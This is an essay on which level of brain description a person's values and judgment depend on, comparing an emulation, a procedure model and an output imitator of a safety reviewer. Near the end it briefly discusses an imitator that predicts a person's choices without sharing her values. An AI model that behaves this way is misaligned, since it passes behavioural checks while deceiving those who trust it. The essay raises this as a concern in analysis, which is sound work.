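# The level of neural description at which a person's values and judgment are realized

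## What it means for values to be realized at a level

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular person's mind. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it on a computer. The model should then behave much as the person does. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, is about a cubic millimeter of cortex. Of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in it, 104 have been fully proofread, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

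A brain can be described at many levels, from the motions of its molecules to the habits of the whole person, and any practical copy will leave some of them out. The proposal therefore raises the question of which levels a copy must keep to preserve what the person cares about and how she decides. This question belongs as much to philosophy of mind as to neuroscience, and it also applies to cruder copies that need no brain scan, such as a language model trained on a person's writing.

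### One researcher, three copies

A researcher reviews safety tests before her company releases a product. The day before a release, she receives a result marked as a pass. She reads the log and finds that the team threw out two failed runs as equipment faults without noting what the fault was. Everyone above her wants her to sign, and nobody would blame her if she did. She refuses and asks the team to repeat the two runs. She has made decisions like this for years, and her colleagues trust her because of it.

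Suppose three groups each make a copy of her. The first scans her brain and builds an emulation that reproduces her neurons and their connections, and her behavior arises from those. The second watches her work until it can write down what she checks when she reviews a result, in what order, and what she does when the checks disagree. It then writes a program, the procedure model, that follows those steps and contains nothing resembling a neuron. The third uses her reports, emails and recorded talk to train an output-level imitator, a system meant to reproduce what she says and does without any requirement that its inner workings match hers. When given the Thursday log, all three copies refuse to sign.

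The researcher's own refusal depended on both her values and her judgment. Her values are her standing dispositions to rank outcomes and to be motivated by that ranking. She ranks an unsafe release below a late one, and this influences what she does. Her judgment is the way she weighs evidence and reasons to reach a decision, including in unfamiliar cases. It led her to see two missing runs as grounds for doubt rather than untidy paperwork. Values and judgment can vary independently. A reviewer with her values but poor judgment would miss the problem and sign in good conscience, while one with her judgment but different values would see the problem and sign anyway.

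Realization is the relation between these traits and her physical makeup. A physical system realizes a mental property when having certain physical properties makes it have the mental one. So to claim that her neurons and synapses realize her values is to claim that anything with the same neurons and synapses, in the same states, would have the same values, regardless of its molecular details. If so, a copy exact to the molecule would also have her values, because its neurons and synapses would be the same too. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap whose terms later writers have largely kept, grant that a one-to-one material copy of a brain would seem to meet every standard of success they list, except perhaps that of being the same person. They also think such a copy is probably far more detailed than it needs to be. The current disagreement is over the coarsest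 description that is still enough.

That disagreement matters in practice to her colleagues, who want to know how she will decide the next case, which will differ in some way from every case in her record. Her record helps them because the values and judgment that produced her earlier decisions will still be there when she makes the next one. A copy has no past of its own, so her record is a guide to what it will do in cases outside that record only if the copy contains whatever produced her decisions.

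The imitator's agreement with her record is especially weak evidence, because its makers trained it to agree. Systems that work very differently inside could pass the same test. It also isn't obvious what produced her record in her own case. She may refuse because she pictures the people who could get hurt, because she dreads being the one who signed, or because she works from a checklist and one box was empty. Each of these would produce the refusal on Thursday, but they would lead to different decisions on a day when every box is ticked and the result is still wrong. A copy could earn trust slowly by building up its own record, but then her colleagues would be trusting it as they would a new hire, and her record would no longer be a reason to trust it.

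### Eleven levels at which to model a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford. One participant, John Fiala, proposed a list of levels at which someone might model a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. The eleven levels fall into four bands.

| Band | Levels | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| Functional modules | 1 Computational module | High-level information and the steps that process it, as in classic AI |
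| Regions and populations | 2 Brain region connectivity; 3 Analog network population model | Whole regions and the links between them; then neurons or groups of neurons by their average activity over time |
| Neurons and synapses | 4 Spiking neural network; 5 Electrophysiology | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses; then ion channels, currents, voltages and chemical modulation |
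| Molecular and below | 6 Metabolome; 7 Proteome; 8 States of protein complexes; 9 Distribution of complexes; 10 Stochastic behavior of single molecules; 11 Quantum | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters; proteins and gene expression; the form and place of protein complexes; single molecules; quantum interactions |

The levels are numbered from coarse grain to fine. Grain is how finely a description distinguishes physical states, so a coarse-grained description treats many different states as one. For example, two bursts of firing with the same average rate but different timing are the same state at level 3 and different states at level 4. From level 4 to level 10, each level keeps what the previous one had and adds to it.

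Models lower in the table need less theory but more data and computing power. The computing power needed rises steeply, and at level 11 it may exceed that of any possible machine. The data become simple but enormous in quantity, recording which molecule is where. At the top, the data are few but very hard to get, because they concern the content of someone's thinking. The procedure model would probably run on a laptop, but its makers have to know how the person thinks, and she may not be able to tell them.

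Her emulation belongs at level 4 or finer, and the procedure model at level 1. Level 2 captures little that is specific to her, since Sandberg and Bostrom take the wiring between regions at that level to be common to the species. The imitator does not belong in the table, because the table ranks descriptions of what goes on inside a brain and the imitator's makers took no position on that.

### Marr's three questions

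The word "level" has a second meaning in this literature, which is easily confused with the first. It comes from *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr argues that to fully understand an information-processing device, one must know what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical medium carries out that procedure. He called these the levels of computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation.

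Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The register computes addition, rather than multiplication, because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles paid for separately cost the same as one, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The procedure might be to write the prices in Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. The medium is wires and transistors. A child doing the sum on paper may follow the same procedure in a different medium, and a machine working in binary would compute the same function by a different procedure. The choice of function, procedure or medium limits the options for the other two but doesn't determine them.

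Marr's three questions all arise at every level of organization, meaning every size scale of parts in a system. Marr himself gave some encouragement to reading the questions as three sizes, with the whole person at the top, circuits in the middle, and cells and molecules at the bottom, when he tied synaptic mechanisms and action potentials, the electrical pulses that neurons send, mainly to the question of the medium. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argued that the scheme mixes up two different moves. One is to break a thing into smaller parts. The other is to ask what a part does in the system around it instead of what it is like in itself, which needs no change of size. For example, the same air valve in a carburetor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. For McClamrock, how many levels of organization a system has is an empirical question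 about that system. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, also treat Marr's levels as levels of analysis and not of organization.

A single synapse changes its strength according to recent firing, plausibly because this lets the circuit retain which events occurred together. One procedure for this is to strengthen the connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken it when the order is reversed. Calcium ions, receptor proteins and similar components carry out this procedure.

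The same analysis applies to a circuit. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a brainstem network that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. The network computes a mathematical integral because position is the integral of velocity. On one common model, the procedure is feedback, in which neurons excite one another and so hold a running total. The medium is cells in two brainstem nuclei. Bechtel and Shagrir also raise questions of procedure at smaller and larger scales, among genes that switch each other off inside a cell and among whole brain regions.

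The researcher, as a whole person, works out whether the evidence is good enough for release. This is the right question because a wrong approval affects people who never saw the log. Her procedure might start with what the team left out. Its physical medium is her brain, which is connected to the rest of her body.

Both copies, the emulation and the procedure model, preserve a procedure and change the medium. A level 4 program has no membranes or ions, but it keeps the rule by which neurons turn incoming pulses into outgoing ones. The procedure model keeps the rule by which a person turns a test log into a decision. Anyone who expects either copy to have the woman's values is assuming multiple realizability, the thesis that different kinds of physical state can realize the same kind of mental state. Saying that values depend on the algorithm and not on the hardware therefore settles little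 unless one also says whether the algorithm is the synapse's, the circuit's or the woman's.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level functions. In their usage a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They make this exact in a footnote. A system has a state x at time t, receives an input I and produces an output O:

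x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

For the researcher, I is the log and the messages from her managers, O is what she says and does, and x is the condition of her brain. The rule f takes her from one condition to the next, and g turns her condition into behavior. A copy has its own state X, its own rule F and its own readout G. It simulates her if, starting from a close enough state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. (The inequality in the footnote actually bounds the gap between the states, a stronger demand than the one in the words. Later writers follow the words.) It emulates her if, in addition, F is the same as f up to a one-to-one relabeling of states. That is, there is some one-to-one map h from her states to the copy's such that

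h(f(I, x)) = F(I, h(x))

Translating her state and then letting the copy take a step gives the same result as letting her take the step and then translating. The translation lets a number in a computer's memory stand in for the voltage across a membrane. The condition on F rules out a copy that has the wrong dynamics but uses a clever readout to produce matching outputs.

For example, a counter might have four states, 0 to 3. It moves forward one state at each tick, returns to 0 after 3, and lights a lamp in the odd states. Pressing its button in state 3 holds the counter there for that tick, and pressing it in any other state does nothing. A second counter that follows the same rules but has the seasons as its states emulates the first, because relabeling the states turns one into the other. A blinker that alternates between on and off and ignores the button matches the lamp as long as nobody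 presses the button in state 3, possibly for years. But its two states can't be matched one-to-one with the counter's four, so it only simulates the counter, and only for the inputs that people have happened to try.

Without the button, an engineer who describes the counter only as odd or even can predict everything it will do in those terms, and the blinker perfectly emulates the counter under that description. With the button, the coarse description fails because what an odd counter does next depends on whether it is at 1 or 3. Whether this kind of coarse description works for brains depends on scale separation, the condition in which the details of smaller or faster processes do not affect larger or slower behavior.

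Everything therefore depends on what x includes, which the formula doesn't specify. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a one-to-one model with all the relevant properties of the original, and they call the choice of relevant properties a crucial issue. For a computer, these are usually the bits in memory and the way the processor changes them. The electronics can usually be ignored, though emulating an analog video effect might require modeling them. By the roadmap's standard, an individual brain has been emulated if the copy responds as that brain would, resembles it more than it resembles any other brain, and retains most of its memories and skills. The standard doesn't explicitly mention values or judgment.

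Taken strictly, the definition would also exclude all brains. In a chaotic system, the smallest initial difference grows until the two histories no longer resemble each other, and as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a weaker standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By this standard, the emulated researcher has to stay within the range of what the woman could have done. The emulation can refuse in different words, or not refuse on some reruns if the woman herself might have wavered.

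The reason to want matching dynamics is to get unfamiliar cases right. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, compare two weather forecasts, one based on the statistics of previous days and one on a detailed model of atmospheric currents. The two may agree much of the time, but Linssen and Koene expect the mechanistic model to do better in conditions that nobody adjusted it for. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar argument about a language model trained on a person's diary. They argue that if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none, because a diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the writer's brain. This seems right, but the diary is an illustration, not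 a test result, and the argument doesn't establish how often the language model would be wrong about the person's next decision.

The procedure model is harder to classify. By Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, it could be an emulation at level 1 if her reasoning really does follow the steps its makers wrote down. But it could never meet the minimum requirements set by Zanichelli and colleagues. Their "minimal brain emulation" needs, among other things, an accurate map of the synaptic connections, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and several interacting systems of chemical modulation. They add that meeting these requirements doesn't make an emulation faithful, since faithfulness is measured separately, by how well its predictions match the original. A model could have every kind of part that her brain has and still sign on Friday because some of the connection strengths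 were set wrong.

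## The view that functional organization is enough

Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain, a belief or a value because of the role it plays, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states. If functionalists are right, a copy of the researcher needs states that play the same roles as hers, but it doesn't need her molecules. The main argument for functionalism starts from multiple realizability. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, still describes the picture of the mind that grew out of that argument as the mainstream one, although he is among its critics.

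### Putnam and Fodor

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, in the way that water is H2O. Hilary Putnam challenged this identity theory in 1967, using pain as his example. He argued that its defenders would have to find a physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be in, but that no creature incapable of pain can be in (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*). Putnam granted that evolution might always arrive at one such state, but he thought this was an ambitious hypothesis.

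The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts his argument in three lines, which come to this:

1. Different kinds of physical state can realize each kind of mental state.
2. If different kinds of physical state can realize a kind of mental state, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. So no kind of mental state is identical to a kind of physical state.

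The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise nearly follows from the meaning of "identical", since if pain were the firing of a certain nerve fiber, nothing could have one without the other. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first premise, which Putnam defended mostly on empirical grounds. Brains differ greatly across the species that seem to feel pain, and separate lineages have evolved similar abilities independently. He also cited robots and Martians, which seem at least possible. One clear case would refute the identity theory, because the theory was meant to hold for every kind of mental state.

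Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 from single mental states to whole sciences:

1. To reduce psychology to physics, one needs laws that pair each psychological kind with a physical kind.
2. If many unlike physical states realize one psychological kind, the physical side of such a law is a long list: this state, or that one, or that other one.
3. A list like that is very unlikely to be a kind that any physical science recognizes, or to appear in any of its laws.
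4. So psychology very probably does not reduce to physics.

Fodor held that every particular mental event is also a particular physical event, and denied only that kinds of mental event correspond to kinds of physical event.

David Lewis thought the identity theory could still be true if pain is one physical state in humans and a different one in mollusks. He compared pain to the winning number in a weekly lottery, which is a single number each week but can be 61 one week and 03 the next. His view makes little difference to the question of copying a person, because it still allows a creature with a different makeup to be in pain if something in it plays the role of pain.

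These arguments concern what the researcher's values are not, and leave open what a system must have in order to have them. Ned Block and Fodor argued separately, in 1972, for the positive claim that functional organization is enough. They suggested that mental kinds resemble mousetraps and valve lifters, which are defined by what they do and can be built in many ways, so a functional description looks abstract enough to fit them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is a reasonable hypothesis, not a deduction. A person can accept everything Putnam said in 1967 and still reject functionalism. Putnam eventually rejected it himself, arguing in 1988 that two systems could share a mental state without being in the same computational state.

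### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) argues more directly that organization is enough in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. His principle of organizational invariance holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. He specifies a functional organization by the number of components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. Chalmers also requires each component of one system to have a counterpart in the other, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's condition for emulation required only a relabeling of whole states.

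A description is "fine enough" if it determines what the system can do and is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be.

Chalmers argues by supposing the opposite, that a silicon system called Robot could share his functional organization and experience nothing. He then imagines replacing one of his neurons with a chip that does the same local job, with small converters to handle the electrical and chemical signals. Next, a neighboring neuron is replaced and the two chips are linked directly, and the process continues until no neurons are left. Every system in the series has the same dispositions, but Chalmers, at one end, is at a basketball game seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, while Robot, at the other end, experiences nothing.

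If experience disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron with a chip would eliminate a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law contains a jump of that kind. If experience faded instead, Joe, a man partway through the replacement, would see a tepid pink but say and judge that the uniforms are bright red. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes much harder to believe than the alternative, that experience doesn't fade and Robot is conscious.

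This doesn't rule out that Robot has different experiences, such as blue where Chalmers has red, so Chalmers adds a second case. He divides the series into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain with silicon. Ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, so the experiences of two neighboring systems must differ noticeably. Chalmers then imagines that the silicon version of the tenth on which those systems differ is installed in his own head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip of the switch changes his experience from red to blue or back while he looks straight at the apple on his desk, but he notices nothing because his organization hasn't changed. Chalmers presents both cases as plausibility arguments and says that an opponent can still reject the conclusion by accepting implausible consequences.

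The principle of invariance applies only if a system has the required functional organization. Chalmers says that if no chip can do what a neuron does, then a silicon duplicate of a brain is impossible and the principle does not apply to silicon. Mogensen makes the same point in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, noting that invariance is consistent with the laws of nature allowing only neurons, glia and the like to have that organization.

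### From consciousness to values

Chalmers's argument is about experience, and his thought experiment assumes that a person's dispositions survive the replacement of her neurons. A conclusion about the researcher's values requires the further premise that her values and judgment depend only on her functional organization at the level of detail that determines her dispositions.

If values are dispositions, the premise is easy to accept, and easier than the corresponding claim about consciousness. Chalmers comes close to defending it in his reply to John Searle. Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the system has no room for a new belief or desire. The remaining neurons are a subset of those that supported the patient's ordinary beliefs, they work as they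 did before, and nothing else in the processing has changed. The same reply works for the researcher. If chips replaced her neurons one by one, the system would have no room for a new indifference to injured strangers while her disposition to refuse stayed the same.

Some people will say that caring about strangers involves feeling something for them, and that a system with the right rankings but no feelings doesn't have her values. On that view, the argument for values also depends on Chalmers's argument for consciousness, and any doubts about that argument apply here too. But to predict whether the copy will sign, her colleagues need to know only its dispositions.

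The copy must also have the original's functional organization, which is a more demanding condition than it may seem. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, suggests counting a neuron's changes to itself among its outputs, since they alter how it will respond later. A chip that matched a neuron's firing on the day of the operation but never changed would fail this test. A researcher built from such chips would keep her opinions but would no longer learn from her mistakes.

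### Three things "functional" can mean

People use "functionally the same" in at least three senses. Two systems may give the same output for every input, or they may get from input to output by the same steps. Or they may have corresponding parts that affect one another in corresponding ways, which is what Chalmers requires.

Two programs can put a list of four numbers in ascending order by different steps. The merging program splits the list into two pairs, orders each pair, and builds the final list by repeatedly taking the smaller of the pairs' front numbers. The sweeping program makes three full passes along the list, comparing neighbors and swapping any two that are in the wrong order. Given 2, 1, 4, 3, both programs return 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list of four numbers.

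If the comparisons are noisy, a program sometimes mistakes the larger of two numbers for the smaller. On this list the merging program normally makes four comparisons and never revisits one, so any single mistake remains in the result. If the mistake is in the comparison of 1 with 3, the output is 3, 1, 2, 4. The sweeping program makes nine comparisons. A later sweep corrects any single mistake in the first two sweeps, and a single mistake in the last sweep leaves two neighbors swapped, as in 1, 3, 2, 4. If each comparison has a one percent chance of error, the merging program fails about 4 percent of the time and the sweeping program about 3 percent. The rates are close, but about a quarter of the merging program's failures put the 3 first, and the sweeping program must make at least two mistakes to do that.

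Two machines can also follow the sweeping procedure step for step but have different parts. Suppose one machine sends all nine comparisons through a single circuit, while another has three circuits, one for each pair of neighboring places. If one circuit in each machine breaks and reports every pair it checks as correctly ordered, the first machine returns 2, 1, 4, 3 unchanged. If the second machine's broken circuit is the one for the last two places, that machine returns 1, 2, 4, 3. All of these systems give the same output when nothing goes wrong, but noise makes the outputs of the two procedures differ, and damage does the same for the two machines.

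Among the copies of the researcher, the imitator is meant to match her outputs, the procedure model her steps, and the emulation the organization of her parts. Her comparisons are noisy when she is tired, the log is misleading, or she likes the manager asking for a signature. If she habitually rechecks what she first let through, she will catch some of her errors. A copy that reaches her usual verdicts in a single pass will not catch them, and it may also make kinds of errors she never makes.

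Chalmers's argument covers only the third kind of sameness, so it does not support the imitator. It could support the procedure model only if the steps its makers wrote down happened to determine all the researcher's dispositions, including how she makes mistakes and recovers from them. In that case, the coarse description would be fine-grained enough.

### The grain objection

Whether many mechanisms can realize the same mental state depends partly on how strictly one counts states as the same. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1999) accused their opponents of using two standards. These philosophers count human pain and octopus pain as one kind of state, even though the two have different causes and effects (an octopus in pain may squirt ink), but they compare the two brains in detail and count them as different kinds. This makes multiple realization look common.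 Bechtel and Mundale argue that if we describe both mental states and brain states coarsely, humans and octopuses may share a kind of brain state as well as a kind of pain, whereas if we describe both finely, they share neither.

Bechtel and Mundale also appeal to how neuroscientists work. Researchers divide the brain into areas partly by what the areas do and partly by comparing species, and they study vision in macaques to learn about vision in people. Bechtel and Mundale take this to show that neuroscientists assume a common realization across species. This argument is weaker than the one about grain. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to their paper, objects that a proper test would look at traits that evolved separately, not at brain structures that two species inherited from a common ancestor.

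Grain is also less clear than it sounds. Mental kinds are easy to list in finer and finer detail: pain, mammalian pain, human pain, one man's pain at noon. Aizawa (2007), in the blog discussion *What is "the grain problem"?*, asked for a matching list of brain kinds. Pete Mandik, a former student of Bechtel's, offered one for vision, running from all processing behind the retina, through one of the cortex's two visual streams, to a single area within that stream. Aizawa answered that Bechtel and Mundale need a level that covers both people and octopuses, and this list has none. Without such a list, their claim that mental and brain kinds will line up when the grains match has yet to be shown. Their complaint that philosophers have been lax about what counts as the same mental state doesn't depend on that claim.

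Lawrence Shapiro made a related complaint in 2000. He argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one don't realize the kind "corkscrew" in two ways, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew do work differently, but Shapiro argued that this makes them two kinds of thing, and that the only laws covering both are "numbingly dull", such as "corkscrews remove corks". In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro draw on considerations like these to doubt that multiple realization is as widespread as philosophers have assumed, or that there is good reason to expect many more examples. Cao reports that they put the burden of proof on defenders of multiple realization and lean toward an updated identity theory.

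The critics accept a proposed example only if the two systems really do the same thing and the difference in how they do it is greater than what would explain small differences in the result. A mechanical watch and a digital watch meet these conditions, but two watches do not if one runs slow because its spring is a little too long and the other runs fast because its spring is a little too short.

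A well-known experiment with ferrets is a promising example of different neural mechanisms performing the same function, but it fails on both counts. Experimenters redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. But Polger relates the skeptics' answer that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so the function was not quite the same, and that their sound-processing cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the mechanism was not clearly different.

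Cao argues that far fewer materials could stand in for a neuron than Putnam originally supposed. What a thing has to do limits what it can be made of, and the limit tightens as it does more jobs at once. A mousetrap has only one job, while a neuron has many that are closely tied to its metabolism. Cao doubts multiple realization for the full range of what a mind does in ordinary life, but is agnostic or even optimistic about it for very specific abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer properties matter.

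### The replies

In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf answers with the example of lateral inhibition in the eye, where a strongly stimulated light-sensing cell dampens the signals from its neighbors, which sharpens edges. The horseshoe crab's compound eye does this through an almost randomly wired tangle of fibers that uses histamine as its transmitter. A mammal's retina does it through orderly layers of specialized cells that use GABA, some of which also have direct electrical connections. Engineers have built silicon retinas that do it with no transmitter. These systems differ in far more than the exact shape of their inhibition, so they pass the critics' test. They also seem to be the kind of evidence called for in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, since horseshoe crabs and mammals are only remotely related.

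Weiskopf also denies that describing mental kinds and their physical realizers at the same level of detail would eliminate multiple realization. Whether the descriptions are coarse or fine, a mental kind could still have several physical realizers. The right level of detail depends on what one wants to explain. The crab and the mammal both see illusory bright and dark stripes at the edges of a gradient, and on the standard account, which Weiskopf admits may be wrong, lateral inhibition in general is enough to explain why. Explaining the width and brightness of the stripes one animal sees requires the particular form of inhibition in that animal's eye.

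Artificial systems raise another problem for the objection. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) consider defining "brain state" coarsely enough to cover an artificial neural network. The prefrontal cortex, for instance, would be defined as whatever carries out planning and control. Planning would then have a single realizer, but that realizer could be made of neurons or silicon, so it would itself be multiply realizable.

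Other evidence comes from within a single species. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett claim that distinct neural properties realize many of the same human psychological properties, both in different people and in one person at different times. They cite evidence from the primary visual cortex. In macaques, the arrangement of neurons that respond to lines at different angles varies between animals, as does the size of the bands of cortex that favor one eye. In adult animals, a small share of the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals appears or disappears over a few months. Aizawa and Gillett concede that nobody has yet traced these differences to a particular psychological property, so the evidence is only suggestive.

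For the question of copying, changes in one person's brain over time are much more useful evidence than differences between people's brains. Differences between people might be what makes one reviewer more cautious than another, in which case they are evidence that fine structure matters. But if a researcher weighs harms in June as she did in March, and some of her dendritic spines have come and gone in between, then weighing harms in her way doesn't require an exact inventory of spines. Even so, she still had her own living brain, which had changed only a little, so the evidence doesn't show how far a mechanism could depart from it.

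### "Honest" and "weighs harms as she does"

The grain objection applies more strongly to values than to pain, because people almost always describe one another's values coarsely. The researcher's colleagues call her honest, for example, but people can be honest for very different reasons, such as pride, religious conviction, or knowing that they lie badly. A mind built on quite different principles could plausibly be honest too. "Honest" is a coarse description, like "lateral inhibition in general", and honesty is probably multiply realizable if any character trait is.

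But suppose two honest reviewers read the same log and report it truthfully. One would hold a release for a month to avoid a one in ten thousand chance of a serious injury. The other would do so only for a one in a thousand chance. They will disagree about every product whose risk falls between those figures, and knowing that both are honest doesn't help anyone predict which of them will sign. A law that covers all honest reviewers, such as that they don't hide failed runs, is true and useful to an employer, but it is close to what Shapiro meant by dull. The reviewer's colleagues trust her for the specific way she weighs a given harm against a given benefit.

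A single threshold, such as one in ten thousand, is easy to realize in another medium, even a spreadsheet. But the researcher's weighing of harms isn't one number. It depends on who bears the risk, whether they agreed to it, how far she believes the estimate, and how the case resembles others that went badly, and it extends to products nobody has designed yet. Adding each of these details to the description rules out some mechanisms that fit the shorter version. Weiskopf is right that several mechanisms may fit even a detailed description, and a brain made of Chalmers's chips would be one of them if such chips are possible. So "weighs harms as she does" may well be multiply realizable, but by a much narrower range of mechanisms than "honest".

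Nobody has a full description of how the researcher weighs considerations, either. McGrath and Russin compare psychology with chess. The rules of chess are complete and public, so anyone can check whether a set of coconuts in the sand realizes a game, and changing the rules makes it a different game. Psychological terms such as "cognitive control" and "honest" leave much unspecified, so a system can fit one loosely while working in ways nobody expected. If a copy's makers show that it is honest in this loose sense and then treat it as meeting the strict standard for being like her, they have changed the meaning of their claim. McGrath and Russin also argue that multiple realizability doesn't justify ignoring the brain. Someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching games would be foolish to ignore the shapes of the pieces. Similarly, anyone trying to work out how the researcher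 makes judgments has reason to study her brain, because it is the only working example.

Putnam once wrote that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter. That is true if the cheese could have the right organization, and the arguments in this debate, at their best, establish a conditional claim of this kind. They support the claim that there is, or could be, some mechanism other than her neurons that realizes her values. It doesn't follow that every mechanism with outputs like hers realizes them. The merging and sweeping programs, for example, had the same outputs on every list until the comparisons became noisy. Cao finds a version of this mistaken inference in the argument that problem solving must be multiply realizable because a machine can either speak an answer or show it on a screen. The answer can take any form because its readers know how to translate it, and this doesn't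 show whether a different process could have done the same thinking. Similarly, "I won't sign" means the same in an email as it does across a table, but whoever trains a system on such sentences still has to show that the resulting mechanism is among those that realize her values.

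## The view that a good enough imitation of outputs is enough

Chalmers's argument doesn't support the imitator, so anyone who wants to trust one needs different grounds. Jacob Cannell, who writes about machine learning and the brain, has proposed some. At a workshop on brain emulation, he joined a small group that called its approach "lo-fi uploading". The group thought that working out the detailed neuroscience for a model built up from neurons and receptors would be far too complex and expensive, so they wanted to skip most of it.

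### Distilling a person from behavior

Cannell's argument has four steps:

1. A copy only has to function as the original does, so its makers can aim for that directly.
2. If they collect a large amount of informative data on what goes into a system and what comes out, the data indirectly encode the structure that produced them.
3. Training an artificial neural network on those data can recover part of that structure.
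4. So the makers can ignore facts such as where each kind of receptor protein sits, which are many levels removed from what the copy has to do.

Cannell calls the third step distillation, the usual name in machine learning for training one network on the outputs of another. He thinks engineers already partly do this with human brains. Large vision datasets contain pictures and the descriptions people wrote after looking at them, so a network that learns to match the two picks up something of how human vision works.

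The four-state counter described earlier makes the second step more plausible. Someone who sees only its lamp and button can discover that it has hidden states, because pressing the button while the lamp is on sometimes prolongs the light and sometimes doesn't. But she will discover this only if her record includes presses at the right moments. She can't learn from the record whether the counter contains gears or transistors, and if Cannell is right, she doesn't need to know.

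Cannell asks for "highly informative" data and claims to recover only some of the structure, and both qualifications matter a lot for a person. Ten years of the safety researcher's reports may contain hundreds of routine approvals and three or four days when every box was ticked but the result was still wrong. The routine approvals carry little information about what she does on those few days.

Cannell would try the method on a mouse first. The mouse would live in a laboratory with cameras and sensors on the walls and on its body, and engineers would simulate the same laboratory with a digital mouse in it. They would then train a neural network to control the digital body until it behaved like the real one. The simulated physics and graphics would have to be differentiable, meaning that training can trace an error in the digital mouse's movements back to the network settings that caused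 it. If this worked, Cannell would call the result a functional upload of the mouse. A second network could then learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans, so that engineers could later combine scans and behavior. He grants that neuroscience would help engineers choose the network's design. A mouse is easier to study than a person in one respect, because experimenters can film it all day and put it in new situations whenever they like, which they can't do throughout a person's career.

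Other versions use different data. In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who was in the same workshop group, proposes a network module for each brain region. The modules would train together on whatever brain recordings exist, until the whole also produced the right large-scale signals, such as electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Engineers would then fit this general model to one person by scanning only the regions that distinguish her from other people. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of uploads, describes a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, that engineers first train on humans in general and then fine-tune on one individual, perhaps using only statistical data about her. The essay says the technical details "don't really matter much", which is reasonable when discussing what rights uploads should have, because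 it assumes that the copy is already faithful, but the safety researcher's colleagues can't assume that.

Both proposals start from people in general and then correct for the individual. The main difficulty for the copies that exist today is whether that correction is big enough.

### Dennett's principle

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan to upload people before 2040, one participant suggested training a giant transformer to predict neural activity instead of words. Sandberg asked whether such projects would produce something human-like or merely "humanish", meaning that it would look and behave like a person but work differently. He guessed that the problem would sort itself out, citing a principle he credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the simplest way to fake many things is to be them.

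The easiest way to imitate the safety researcher for years may be to have her judgment. A forger could fake one refusal with a single sentence, but over years he would also have to fake her approvals, her reasons, her second thoughts and her answers to awkward questions from people who know her, and keep them all consistent.

Sandberg offered this as a guess. He also relied on the structural constraints that come with emulating a brain, which a network trained only on someone's words doesn't have. He wanted experiments to test whether a copy's responses have the same kinds of causes as the original's. Lisa Thiergart, another participant, worried that training might produce a system with similar inputs and outputs that behaves unpredictably in new situations.

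Another objection is that predicting a person may be harder than being her. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay that favors uploading, takes this argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose the researcher would refuse a certain release seven times in ten. Each run of a simulation of her gives one refusal or one approval. But training usually scores a network on the probability it gave to what the person did. To score well, the network has to estimate the seven in ten, which would take many runs of a simulation. Training may therefore favor a system that is cleverer than she is and works out what she would do. Like an actress from another planet who learns to play her, such a system wouldn't need to share her values.

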